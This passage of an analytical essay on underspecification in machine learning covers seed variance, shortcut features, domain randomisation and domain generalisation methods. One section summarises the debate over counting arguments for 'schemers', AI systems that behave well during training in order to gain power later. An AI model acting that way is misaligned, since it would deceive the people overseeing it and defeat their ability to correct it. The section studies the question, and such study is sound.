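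Miller and colleagues report clear exceptions. One is Camelyon17, where models detect tumours in tissue slides and the shifted test uses slides from a new hospital. Models with 95% held-out accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Another is CIFAR-10 with random noise added to the pictures, where R² was 0.44. R² rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the pictures.

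They also reply directly to D'Amour and colleagues. They accept the evidence from retinal images and some kinds of image corruption, but not the evidence from skin photographs, where the four p-values were 0.54, 0.42, 0.29 and 0.03, uncorrected for multiple comparisons. They see no clear contradiction between the two studies.

### What a trend across models leaves open

A line can fit many architectures closely even if retrainings of one of them scatter a lot. R² depends on how widely the models vary, and models in these plots range from poor to excellent. If their accuracies under shift have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the probit scale, an R² of 0.996 leaves a standard deviation of about 0.03 around the line, or roughly one percentage point for a model with 70% accuracy. Retrainings of one network have almost the same held-out accuracy, so the line predicts almost the same accuracy under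 shift for all of them and can't be used to tell which is better.

ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions, shows both patterns. Miller and colleagues cite it as a test on which different models' accuracy can be predicted from their ImageNet accuracy. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained 1,000 copies of a single network on ImageNet and found that their ImageNet accuracy explained less than 1% of the variation in their ObjectNet accuracy. But the standard deviation of their ObjectNet accuracy was only about 0.18 points after removing sampling noise, which most users could ignore. On the pixelated pictures of D'Amour and colleagues it was 2.4 points.

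A more serious objection is that the trend can run the other way. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) returned to Camelyon17 and took ten networks that the dataset's creators had trained with different seeds. They retrained only the last layer of each, using ten new seeds and one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. They trained another 24,000 with a penalty that pushes models to rely on different features.

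Within most of the ten groups, longer training slightly raised held-out accuracy and lowered accuracy at the new hospital. The pattern was much clearer among the models trained with the penalty, which covered a wider range. Accuracy at the new hospital first rose with held-out accuracy and then fell.

Teney and colleagues also showed how easily researchers can miss this pattern. When they kept only the models trained for ten passes and put all ten groups in one plot, the downward slopes disappeared, leaving a vertical band of models with similar held-out accuracy and very different accuracy at the new hospital. Researchers who discard every model without top held-out accuracy before looking at the shifted test will miss the slopes too. Teney and colleagues also used ordinary training methods, without the penalty, on five other datasets and found inverse correlations of varying strength in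 four.

An inverse correlation indicates structural failure rather than underspecification, as in the two-feature model once its reliable feature was noisy. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that noisy training data combined with nuisance features that carry no useful signal can also produce one. Teney and colleagues admit that nobody knows how common inverse correlations are. They also note that the best published methods for Camelyon17 beat all their own models on both measures, so the trade-off is a limit of ordinary training on those data, not of the task.

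Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular shifted test sets do not contain the kind of shift that makes shortcuts harmful. If cows stand on grass in both the training pictures and the shifted pictures, a model that relies on grass will do well on both, and the plot will show a clean upward line. A developer can't use that line to predict how the model will handle cows on beaches.

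This is a strong reason not to treat the trend as a general guarantee, but the argument could become circular. If a benchmark counted as a proper test only when the trend failed on it, no result could show that shortcuts are harmless in practice. The benchmarks in the table include real changes of time and place, such as newer satellite images and new camera sites. A user whose data change in similar ways has good reason to trust the trend.

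Pooling can hide failures even within a single test set. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for finding groups of similar examples on which the upward trend breaks down, and reports such groups in widely used benchmarks. A search of a large test set for examples that break a trend will find some by chance, so the result matters mainly because the examples in each group have something recognisable in common. The overall trend would be of little use to a hospital whose patients mostly resemble one of these groups.

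*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) compares language models' scores on several shifted test sets after removing the part that in-domain accuracy explains. If some models had found a better solution to the task, the remaining scores should rise and fall together across test sets. Some pairs of test sets correlated positively and others negatively, and the sign for a given pair could change from one model to another. Passing one shifted test is therefore weak evidence that a model will pass the next.

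### How much of the variation between seeds is noise

Suppose a developer trains a network twice and gets test scores of 94.2% and 94.8%. The second network may be better, or it may have scored higher by chance on the particular examples in the test set. Jordan's main contribution is a way to distinguish these two explanations across many runs.

Jordan trained a small network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the seed. Accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. He then split the 10,000 test images into two halves. If some seeds produced better networks, the best runs on one half should also have done well on the other. The best quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, and the single best run was no better than average.

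When a network is retrained, it gets some pictures right on some runs and wrong on others, almost as if each result were the toss of a biased coin. In one pair of pictures, 36.2% of the networks recognised the first and 60.7% the second. If the errors are independent, 0.362 × 0.607, or 21.97%, should recognise both, and the actual figure was 21.83%. Each network gets different pictures right by chance, but these differences largely cancel out over a big enough test set.

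The variance between runs therefore has two parts. For a test set of n examples,

variance of test-set error ≈ variance of true error + (average variance per example)/n

The true error is the error rate over the whole distribution, which is the risk R_P when each mistake counts as 1. The last term is the variance from coin tossing. An example that half the runs get right has a variance of 0.25, and one that every run gets right has a variance of 0. Jordan had thousands of runs, so he could measure the coin tossing directly. Coin tossing alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and he observed 0.149. Subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of √(0.149² − 0.145²), or about 0.03 points, for real differences between networks.

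Chance differences in test error between equally good networks can be large on small test sets. For tasks with two classes, Jordan derives an approximation for the variance of the test error: the average error rate divided by 2n, where n is the number of test examples. The approximation holds under a calibration condition that networks roughly satisfy in practice. With an error rate of 10% and 2,000 test examples, the standard deviation is 0.5 percentage points, so the best and worst of 50 equally good networks would typically differ by more than two points.

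Jordan also fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The two sizes gave very different results.

| Model | Standard deviation on the test set | Estimated standard deviation of true accuracy | Share of variance that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.80 points | 0.21 points | 7% |
| BERT-large | 2.24 points | 2.08 points | 86% |

A developer who fine-tuned BERT-base many times and kept the best run would mostly be selecting for luck. The BERT-large runs really did differ, but that isn't clear evidence of underspecification either. Test accuracy could vary by more than 15 points because fine-tuning was unstable, and a run with a poor held-out score doesn't belong in the near-optimal set. Jordan cites earlier work suggesting that longer training with smaller steps reduces this instability.

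So far, this supports the critics. Many published differences between seeds on ordinary test sets are probably noise, and a half-point difference between two seeds means very little. But underspecification is a claim about how models that are equally good on the training distribution behave elsewhere. Jordan's result confirms that standard training produces such models, and he found that they do not stay equally good on other distributions. The table gives his estimates for the 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, with test-set noise removed.

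| Test set | Standard deviation of true accuracy |
|---|---|
| ImageNet, held-out | 0.034 points |
| ImageNet-V2 (new photographs collected in the same way) | 0.071 points |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 points |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and other renditions) | 0.181 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 0.257 points |

The real differences were five to eight times as large on the last three test sets as on held-out ImageNet pictures. Jordan calls this an exception to his main finding and doesn't know why it happens. Even so, the best and worst of 50 networks would typically differ by only a little over one point on drawings. Noise of this kind can't explain the largest differences in earlier experiments, such as the 0% to 66% range among the copies of BERT.

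Fixing one source of randomness does little to reduce the variation between trained networks. Jordan multiplied a single weight by 1.001 at the start of training and changed nothing else. After 128 passes through the data, the altered network's predictions differed from the original's on 5.14% of test pictures, compared with 5.19% for networks trained with different seeds. A developer who records the seed can reproduce a particular network exactly, but even a tiny change elsewhere in the pipeline leads to a different one.

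Small real differences between seeds also limit what a larger test set can establish. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, study papers on medical imaging that claim one method beats another. The usual calculation allows only for the limited number of patients. They add a term for the seed of each method, so the squared uncertainty of the difference between methods A and B becomes

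SE² + δ_A² + δ_B²

SE is the ordinary standard error, which shrinks as the test set grows. The δ terms are the standard deviations between seeds, and they stay the same however many patients the test includes.

If A beats B by one point and both δ terms are one point, the uncertainty is √2, or about 1.4 points, even with unlimited patients, and the chance that A is really no better is about 24%. A would need a lead of about 2.3 points to bring that chance below 5%. In simulations with realistic test sets, Sanchez and colleagues found that the lead would need to be more than three points, and many published improvements are smaller.

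Jordan's decomposition suggests that this correction is too large. The one-point figure comes from studies that tested retrained models on between 16 and 188 cases, so some of it must be chance variation from the small test sets. The ordinary standard error already covers that variation, so adding the one-point figure counts part of it twice. Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge that they may overestimate the risk of false claims for large test sets. They expect the differences between seeds to shrink overall on those sets but to remain substantial for some groups of patients.

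### When the learner settles what the data leave open

In the two-feature model, the starting weights determined which feature the predictor used because the features were equally easy to learn. Suppose instead that x1 = y and x2 = 3y in training. Any weights with w1 + 3w2 = 1 fit perfectly. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the size of its feature, so w2 grows three times as fast as w1. If both weights start at zero, training ends at w1 = 0.1 and w2 = 0.3, so x2 contributes 90% of the prediction and x1 contributes 10%.

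If the starting weights are drawn at random between −0.01 and 0.01, the share from x1 always ends up between 0.088 and 0.112. The data allow infinitely many predictors, but the pipeline returns nearly the same one every time because its inductive bias favours the larger feature.

Neural networks similarly tend to rely on simple features, a tendency called simplicity bias. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) joined pictures of handwritten digits to photographs of vehicles, so that a 0 always came with one kind of vehicle and a 1 with another. Either half was enough to identify the class. The trained networks relied almost entirely on the digits. Scrambling the vehicles had almost no effect on accuracy, but scrambling the digits reduced it to the level of guessing.

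Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2022) compared more cues in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* They generated pictures of simple shapes in which colour, shape, size and orientation each correlated perfectly with the label, so a network could reach full training accuracy by using any of them. To see which it used, they tested it on pictures in which the cues varied independently. Networks relied mainly on colour. On photographs of faces, where age, gender and ethnicity were equally good cues, they tended to rely on ethnicity.

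Scimeca and colleagues attribute this to the fact that solutions based on the preferred cues took up far more of the space of possible weights. These solutions also lay in flatter regions, where a small change to the weights hardly raises the error. The preferred cues also have shorter descriptions. For example, a program can identify a colour from a few pixels but has to compare many to recognise a shape. Teney and colleagues cite this work as a reason that trying several architectures may not produce very different solutions, since the architectures can share the same bias.

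The near-optimal set may contain a vast number of predictors that training would almost never find. This is perhaps the best argument that underspecification is a smaller problem than the size of the set suggests. Training's bias toward simple predictors is also often useful, and may be one reason why networks with more weights than they need still do well on held-out examples, even though they could have memorised the training set.

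But simplicity bias does not necessarily favour the feature the developer had in mind. In the example with unequal features, if the label in deployment depends on x1 but x2 becomes independent of the label, the expected squared error is 2 × 0.9² = 1.62, worse than always answering 0. If x1 were the larger feature, the error would be only 0.02. The retrained models agree with one another equally well in both cases.

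### Counting possible goals

A similar dispute concerns AI systems that learn goals. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) examines whether training might produce a schemer, a system that behaves well during training in order to gain power later. According to the counting argument for this, a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, whereas almost any long-term goal would give a schemer a reason to perform well until it was free to act. More kinds of schemer than non-schemer would therefore score highly, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

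In the terms used for predictors, the argument is that the near-optimal set consists mostly of schemers and that training amounts to a draw from that set. Carlsmith doesn't rely on this strict version. He gives more weight to a looser one, in which training could lead to scheming in many ways, so the possibility deserves serious attention unless there is some reason to rule it out. He estimated a probability of about 25% that advanced systems trained with the methods of the time would be schemers.

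Belrose and Pope (2024) object in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot generalise. If a network has learned to sort pictures into ten classes, there are 10^1,000 possible ways for it to label 1,000 new pictures, and in almost all of them only about 10% of the labels are correct. Someone who counted these possibilities would predict 10% accuracy. Real networks often exceed 90%, because training does not pick at random from all the functions that fit the data. Belrose and Pope also reject the idea that a goal is a separate part of the system that training fills with one of many possible contents. They put the probability of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

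Their example refutes any argument that counts functions and gives each the same weight. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, replied in the discussion of their post that functions are the wrong thing to count. A function that memorises the training data and answers at random elsewhere needs a long description, so it takes up little of the space of programs or network weights. Counting possibilities weighted by simplicity correctly predicts that networks generalise. A counting argument for scheming could then still hold if schemers also take up a large share of the weighted space.

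How much of the space of weights schemers occupy in a large model is an open question. A schemer might be simple, because one general goal could account for good performance on every task. It might also be complex, because it has to work out each time that performing well serves its goal, a step that a system whose goal is the task itself can skip. Scimeca and colleagues could measure which cues networks preferred because they could make pictures in which colour and shape indicated different labels. Nobody has a comparable measurement for schemers, so the counting argument can't support a confident estimate in either direction.

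The comparison with overfitting shows only that the bias of neural networks favours good answers on new examples from the training distribution. A successful schemer and a system with the intended goal would both give good answers there, so success on such examples is no evidence for one over the other.

These disputes become clearer when one separates whether retrained models agree with one another from whether they do what the developers intended. A strong inductive bias can make the models agree without bringing them closer to the intended behavior, as with the passive verbs that all 100 copies of BERT got wrong. Retraining can show only whether the models agree with one another, so checking them against the developers' intent requires a test case where the intended behavior differs from the alternatives.

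## The case that more varied training data removes the ambiguity

Developers can remove a rival predictor from the near-optimal set by adding training examples that it gets wrong. Supporters of broad training conclude that if the examples vary widely enough, every rival will get some wrong and only the intended predictor will remain. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, expressed this hope for robots trained in simulation, writing that with enough variability, "the real world may appear to the model as just another variation".

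### Counting independent directions

The two-feature example is too small to show how much variation this takes, so suppose each input has five features, x1 to x5, each with mean 0 and variance 1. In training all five equal the label y. A linear predictor

f(x) = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + w3·x3 + w4·x4 + w5·x5

then fits perfectly whenever its weights sum to 1. That is one equation with five unknowns, so the perfect predictors form a four-dimensional family. In deployment only x1 still equals the label, and the other four features are independent of it and of each other. The expected squared error is (1 − w1)² + w2² + w3² + w4² + w5².

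Suppose the training data gains one example in which x2 is −1 while the label and the other features are 1. A perfect fit then also requires w1 − w2 + w3 + w4 + w5 = 1, and subtracting this from the first equation gives w2 = 0. The family shrinks to three dimensions. A thousand more examples in which only x2 differs from the label would not shrink it further, even if each came from a different hospital. Adding examples in which only x3, only x4 or only x5 differs from the label removes the other three dimensions, leaving only the predictor with w1 = 1 and all other weights 0.

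The table shows the effect of making more features vary independently. The last column assumes gradient descent starting with all weights at zero, which spreads the weight equally over the features that still always match the label.

| Features that vary independently of the label | Dimensions left | Deployment error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.80 |
| x2 | 3 | 0.75 |
| x2, x3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| x2, x3, x4 | 1 | 0.50 |
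| x2, x3, x4, x5 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the improvement comes when the last shortcuts are varied, so a developer who varied only one or two and saw little benefit might wrongly conclude that variety doesn't help.

For linear predictors, the number of dimensions left is five minus the number of linearly independent training inputs, regardless of how many datasets those inputs come from. If x2 to x5 all change sign together in the new examples, the equations give only w1 = 1 and w2 + w3 + w4 + w5 = 0, which leaves three dimensions. The weights (1, 3, −3, 0, 0) still fit perfectly and have a deployment error of 18. But gradient descent from zero would return w1 = 1 and set the rest to 0, so a learner biased toward small weights may need less variety than the dimension count implies.

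### Randomised simulators

Applying the rule requires knowing which features to vary and being able to vary them separately. A simulator's programmer can meet both requirements. In domain randomisation, developers train a model on simulated environments sampled from a fixed, deliberately wide distribution. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) describes each simulated observation as generated from two independent variables, one relevant to the task (such as an object's position) and one irrelevant (such as its texture). If the label doesn't depend on the irrelevant variable, minimising the average error over both variables pushes the network to ignore the irrelevant one.

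Tobin and colleagues trained networks in simulation to locate geometric objects on a table from a single camera image. The simulated scenes were unrealistic, with random colours and patterns on every surface, random lights, a slightly different camera position each time and up to ten other objects. On 480 real webcam pictures, the networks located the objects with an average error of about 1.5 cm, and a robot using two of the networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

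The researchers then removed one kind of variation at a time. The table gives the average error on real pictures in centimetres.

| Training | Object alone | With other objects | Partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| All variations | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Fixed camera position | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| No other objects in training | 1.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

When trained without other objects present, the network still located a lone object well, but its error roughly quadrupled when other objects were on the table. Randomizing textures, lights and camera positions did not make up for the lack of other objects in training, which is what the five-feature model would predict.

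In the linear model, one example per feature is enough, which is also too optimistic. In the team's experiment, accuracy fell significantly with fewer than 1,000 textures, even with 10,000 training images. Errors on real pictures were still about three times those in simulation, so the real world was not quite equivalent to another simulated variation.

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI applied the same idea to a harder problem. One network estimated the cube's position from three cameras and another moved the fingers, and both trained only in simulation. Without randomisation, the vision network misjudged the cube's orientation by about 4° in simulation and 129° in reality. Two orientations picked at random differ by about 126° on average, so on the real cube the network did no better than guessing. With randomisation, the errors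 were 6.5° in simulation and 7.8° in reality, so comparing only the simulated errors would have favoured the network that failed.

For the fingers, the team developed automatic domain randomisation, which changes the distribution of simulated environments during training. Training starts in a single environment. The program then adjusts the range of each property, such as friction or gravity, by testing the policy (the network that chooses the actions) at the edge of that range. It widens the range if the policy performs well enough there and narrows it if the policy performs badly.

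The researchers compared this with manually chosen ranges on a simpler task, turning a block to one target orientation after another. The table gives the average number of successes in a row, with a maximum of 50.

| Training | In simulation | On the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Manual ranges, 13.8 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges, 13.8 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic ranges, longer and larger run | 46.7 | 32.0 |

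The policies in the first two rows had the same architecture, training time and settings apart from the environments. They scored about the same in simulation, but the one trained on wider ranges did almost five times as well on the real hand. Underspecification predicts this pattern, and here wider training data largely corrected the problem.

The evidence is still thin, because each row covers only one policy and ten real trials. Retraining with another seed can also change behaviour under shift, so part of the gap may be luck. The manual ranges were also out of date. An older policy trained with them had averaged 18.8 successes in the team's previous project but only 4.0 in the new one, after changes to the hand and its simulation. Well-chosen narrow ranges can evidently work until the hardware changes. Wider ranges reduce the need for retuning, but new policies trained from scratch on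 fixed ranges took longer to learn when the ranges were wider, and the researchers suspect that a hard enough task would become impossible to learn this way.

### Varied pictures from the web

A collection of web images may contain many variations that nobody individually chose. CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match 400 million web images with their captions, was unusually robust. It lost about six percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, where most ImageNet models lose about 12. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) investigated why in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

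They measured how far a model rises above the usual trend between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift, which is its effective robustness:

ρ(f) = (accuracy of f under shift) − β(accuracy of f on ImageNet)

Here β is the trend for ordinary ImageNet models.

The researchers considered five explanations: the number of images, the kinds of images, the captions used in training, the text prompts used in testing, and the contrastive loss, which rewards the model for matching items that belong together. Earlier work had already ruled out the number of images, because adding images only moves a model along the trend. Neither changing the prompts nor using a contrastive loss reproduced CLIP's advantage.

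To test whether captions make models more robust, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained some models on these pictures with the captions and others on the same pictures with class labels. The two kinds of model followed roughly the same trend, so the captions did not add robustness.

They then kept the varied pictures and removed most of the language. They trained a network on about 15 million Flickr pictures without captions, then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests. CLIP trained on the same collection scored 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two models had similar effective robustness.

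This is good evidence that the choice of pictures matters far more than the training method. Fang and colleagues attribute the effect to diversity, but they compared whole collections rather than increasing diversity in measured steps. A web collection might also do well just because it contains the kinds of pictures that appear in the tests.

CLIP's robustness does not come mainly from near-copies of the test images in its training data. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) reports an experiment that removed training images resembling the test images more closely than ImageNet's training images do. Models trained on the remaining images lost little accuracy and were still far more robust than ImageNet models of similar accuracy.

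However, removing near-copies of particular drawings leaves many other drawings in the data. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues found that at least 6.4% of the images left by the earlier experiment, about 12 million, were drawings, paintings or other renditions. In ImageNet's training set, the share is at least 0.4%, or about 5,000 images. The researchers labelled 19,000 web images by hand, trained a classifier to recognise photographs, and used it to build a training set of 57 million photographs. CLIP did markedly worse on renditions when it trained only on this set. They conclude that web-scale training creates an "illusion" of generalisation to new domains.

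In checks, between 2% and 5% of the images the classifier accepted were not clearly photographs. But any drawings left in the training set would have helped CLIP recognise other drawings, so they can't explain why it did worse.

If the aim is simply a model that recognises drawings, it doesn't matter that the training data included some, so "illusion" is too strong a word. The result even fits the case for varied data. Drawings have flat or simplified textures, so they are distinguishing cases for a predictor that relies on the texture of fur or skin, and removing them returns that predictor to the near-optimal set. But the experiment does count against the stronger claim that enough variety among photographs would prepare a model for drawings.

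### From memorised tasks to a general method

Akkaya and colleagues gave another explanation for why variety helps. Their control policy had a memory, and they suggested that once there were too many environments to memorise a solution for each, it learned a general way of adapting to whichever one it was in. This kind of change can be studied more closely in experiments on in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights.

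In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on linear regression. Each task is a hidden vector w of eight numbers. A prompt contains up to 16 inputs x with outputs y = w·x plus some noise, and the transformer predicts each output from the pairs before it. The researchers drew M hidden vectors at random, trained the transformer on only those, and tested it on new vectors from the same distribution.

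There are two good ways to solve such prompts. The specialised method compares the pairs with the M training vectors and averages those vectors, giving each a weight proportional to

exp(−Σ(y − w·x)² / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise and the sum runs over the pairs seen so far. The general method, ridge regression, estimates the vector directly from the pairs:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

where the rows of X are the inputs, y lists the outputs and I is the identity matrix.

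Suppose each task is defined by one number, its slope, and the training tasks had only the slopes 1 and −1. The noise variance is 0.25, and a new task has a slope of 0.5. After a single pair, x = 1 and y = 0.5, the specialised method puts 98% of the weight on slope 1, and more pairs like it move the estimate closer to 1. Ridge regression estimates 0.4 after one such pair and 0.49 after ten.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like the specialised method and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, they gradually moved towards ridge regression. Training on more prompts from the same tasks made the transformers more specialised, and therefore worse at new tasks, when the number of tasks was below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768. Above that threshold, more prompts brought them closer to ridge regression, even though the number of tasks was still finite.

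The specialised method is the best possible predictor for the training tasks however many there are, so adding tasks doesn't simply produce examples that contradict it. Above the threshold, the transformers' training error was slightly higher than the specialised method's would have been. But the method's advantage shrinks as the training vectors fill the space more densely, because the two methods make increasingly similar predictions. With few tasks, the specialised method is clearly better in training, so failure on new tasks is structural. Once there are many tasks, both methods belong to the near-optimal set for a small tolerance, and the learner's inductive bias favours the general one.

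Limited memory may contribute to that bias, since the specialised method has to store every training vector. The threshold was about eight times as high for the larger of two transformers, and a penalty on large weights lowered it. But Raventós and colleagues also tested a blurred version of the specialised method, meant to imitate a network that stores the vectors imprecisely, and the transformer still outperformed it on new tasks. They suspect that training itself favours simpler solutions in some way they haven't identified.

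Their new tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) instead left a whole region of tasks out of training. Each task was a hidden vector of ten numbers with length 1, and so a point on a sphere. They trained transformers only on points within an angle φ of a fixed direction, then tested them on points all over the sphere.

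When φ was below about 120°, the transformers did well only inside the training region. Above 120°, they did about equally well everywhere, even on vectors pointing almost exactly away from the centre of that region. Noise in the outputs raised the threshold to about 135°, but changing the number of layers or dimensions didn't move it. The transformers also failed, even inside the training region, when it was wide and contained too few distinct tasks.

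A 120° region covers about 94% of the sphere in ten dimensions, so little was left out, although some of the omitted points lay up to 60° from any training task. The experiment also suggests that a nonlinear model needs training data that varies far enough in each direction, as well as in enough directions. Even a 15° region contains vectors in all ten independent directions, yet the transformers trained on it failed elsewhere. Leaving out a direction altogether is worse still. Goddard and colleagues cite other experiments in which transformers failed on vectors perpendicular to all those in training.

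Even the general method works for only one kind of task. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, gave transformers prompts based on kinds of function that were absent from training. The models tended to use a kind of function from training that gave a low error on the prompt. So a transformer trained on every possible linear task would probably still fit a straight line to points from a curve.

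## The case that more varied training data only moves the ambiguity

A sceptic can accept every result in favour of broad training and still doubt that it leaves only the intended predictor. Each new source of data separates some features, leaves others correlated, and may add correlations that the old data didn't have. On this view, broadening the data changes which predictors are near-optimal but may not leave fewer of them.

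### Features that stay tied in every source

Varying the backgrounds of animal photographs doesn't break the correlation between an animal's shape and its fur. If two features occur together in every training source, adding more sources of the same kind can't settle which one the predictor should use. Even CLIP generalised to other domains about as poorly as ImageNet models when Mayilvahanan and colleagues restricted its training data to a single domain.

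In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) worked out how many sources would be enough in a simple model. They studied invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a training method that Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019. IRM uses data from several environments, such as different hospitals, and looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every environment. A shortcut whose relation to the label changes between hospitals should fail this requirement.

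In their model, the label y is 1 or −1. The invariant features have mean y·μ_c in every environment, while the d environmental features have mean y·μ_e, which differs between environments. All the features are normally distributed around their means. The inputs are a linear mixture of the features, and the predictor is linear. The learner has unlimited data from each of E environments and knows which environment each example came from.

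If E is greater than d, then apart from degenerate cases, every useful predictor that meets IRM's requirement relies only on the invariant features. If E is at most d and the environments' means are linearly independent, some predictor that relies on environmental features also meets the requirement and has a lower training error than the intended one. This matches the five-feature example, where removing four shortcuts required four new kinds of example in addition to the ordinary one.

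An example with two hospitals and two environmental features shows why IRM can fail. Suppose one feature has mean 2y in hospital A and y in hospital B, and the other has mean y in A and 2y in B. Each feature's relation to the label changes, but their sum has mean 3y in both hospitals, so it passes the test. If every feature has variance 1 and the single invariant feature has mean y, a classifier that uses the sum is right 98.3% of the time in both hospitals, compared with 84.1% for one that uses the invariant feature. In a hospital where both environmental features had the opposite sign, the classifier that uses the sum would be right only 1.7% of the time.

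A third hospital would expose the sum only if its two means did not add up to 3y. If both means were y, the sum would have mean 2y and be exposed, but if both were 1.5y, the sum would still have mean 3y.

Strictly speaking, this is a structural failure, because the sum improves training accuracy. It still matters here because IRM's extra requirement was meant to exclude such shortcuts but fails to when there are too few environments. Real images presumably have far more environmental features than any dataset has hospitals.

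One good reply from defenders of diversity is that the number of environments needed depends on the learning method. *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) considers a setting where the correlations among the shortcut features also vary randomly between environments. Ordinary training and IRM can still fail there with d environments or fewer, but the paper's method needs a number that grows only with the logarithm of d. It works in rounds, each time keeping only the combinations of features whose variances and correlations match across a fresh group of environments. If each round halved the number of remaining shortcuts, ten rounds would eliminate about 1,000. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2022) presents a method for which the number of environments needed doesn't grow with d.

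These methods are efficient because they make assumptions about how shortcuts vary. Chen and colleagues mention a method that, in their model, needs only a constant number of environments, but they dismiss it as "extremely brittle". None of the methods can remove a shortcut that behaves the same way in every training environment, because it is indistinguishable from an invariant feature.

The other reply is that Rosenfeld and colleagues ask too much by requiring a predictor to work in every conceivable environment. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, require it to work only in most environments drawn at random from the same population as the training ones. If a predictor fails in 10% of all hospitals, the chance that 50 randomly chosen hospitals include none of those is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Ruling out many bad predictors at once takes more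 hospitals, and Dwork and colleagues prove that the number depends on how flexible the class of predictors is and how differently its members perform across hospitals. They assume that at least one predictor in the class does reasonably well everywhere.

This is probably closer to what most users need, and it fits an experiment on artificial data in *Continuous Domain Generalization* (2025), where test error fell below 10% with 20 training domains and below 5% with more than 50. But a hospital with a newly invented scanner doesn't come from the population that the developer sampled. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) argues that guarantees requiring sufficient and diverse training domains are weak because that condition is impractical. Adding more training hospitals therefore reduces the ambiguity for hospitals of familiar kinds, but isn't guaranteed to do so for new kinds.

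### Special methods on real pictures

If the variety in existing datasets were enough to identify the intended features, methods designed to exploit it should beat ordinary training, which pools all the data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tests this with DomainBed, a benchmark of nine training methods, including ordinary training and IRM, and seven image datasets that each contain several domains. PACS, for example, consists of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained on all but one of a dataset's domains and tested on the one left out. They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

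The table gives average accuracy on the unseen domains as a percentage. The rows differ in the data used to choose each method's settings.

| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | IRM | Best of the nine methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training domains | 67.0 | 66.0 | 67.2 |
| Each training domain left out in turn | 63.8 | 62.9 | 64.7 |
| Examples from the test domain | 68.9 | 69.2 | 69.4 |

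No method beat ordinary training by as much as one point on average. The last row isn't a fair test, since a developer wouldn't have data from the test domain, but it is informative about Coloured MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits whose colour is related to the label differently in each domain. With settings chosen on the test domain, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. With settings chosen on held-out examples from the training domains, both scored about 52%. IRM had produced better predictors, but evaluation on the held-out examples didn't select them.

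The gap has widened a little since 2020. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) compares methods on four of the datasets. The best older special method averages 61.9% and ordinary training 59.8%. Ordinary training also reaches 61.9% with a different pretrained network, while IRM reaches only 52.2%. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports improvements of two to four points for its new method on three datasets, with IRM and ordinary training within half a point of each other.

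DomainBed shows that special methods extract little more than ordinary training does from three or so training domains. It is often taken as evidence against varied training data, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz never compared training on few domains with training on many. They also question whether anyone should expect a network to recognise cartoons after seeing only realistic pictures, and point out that collecting some cartoons would be easier.

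### Distinguishing cases that are too rare

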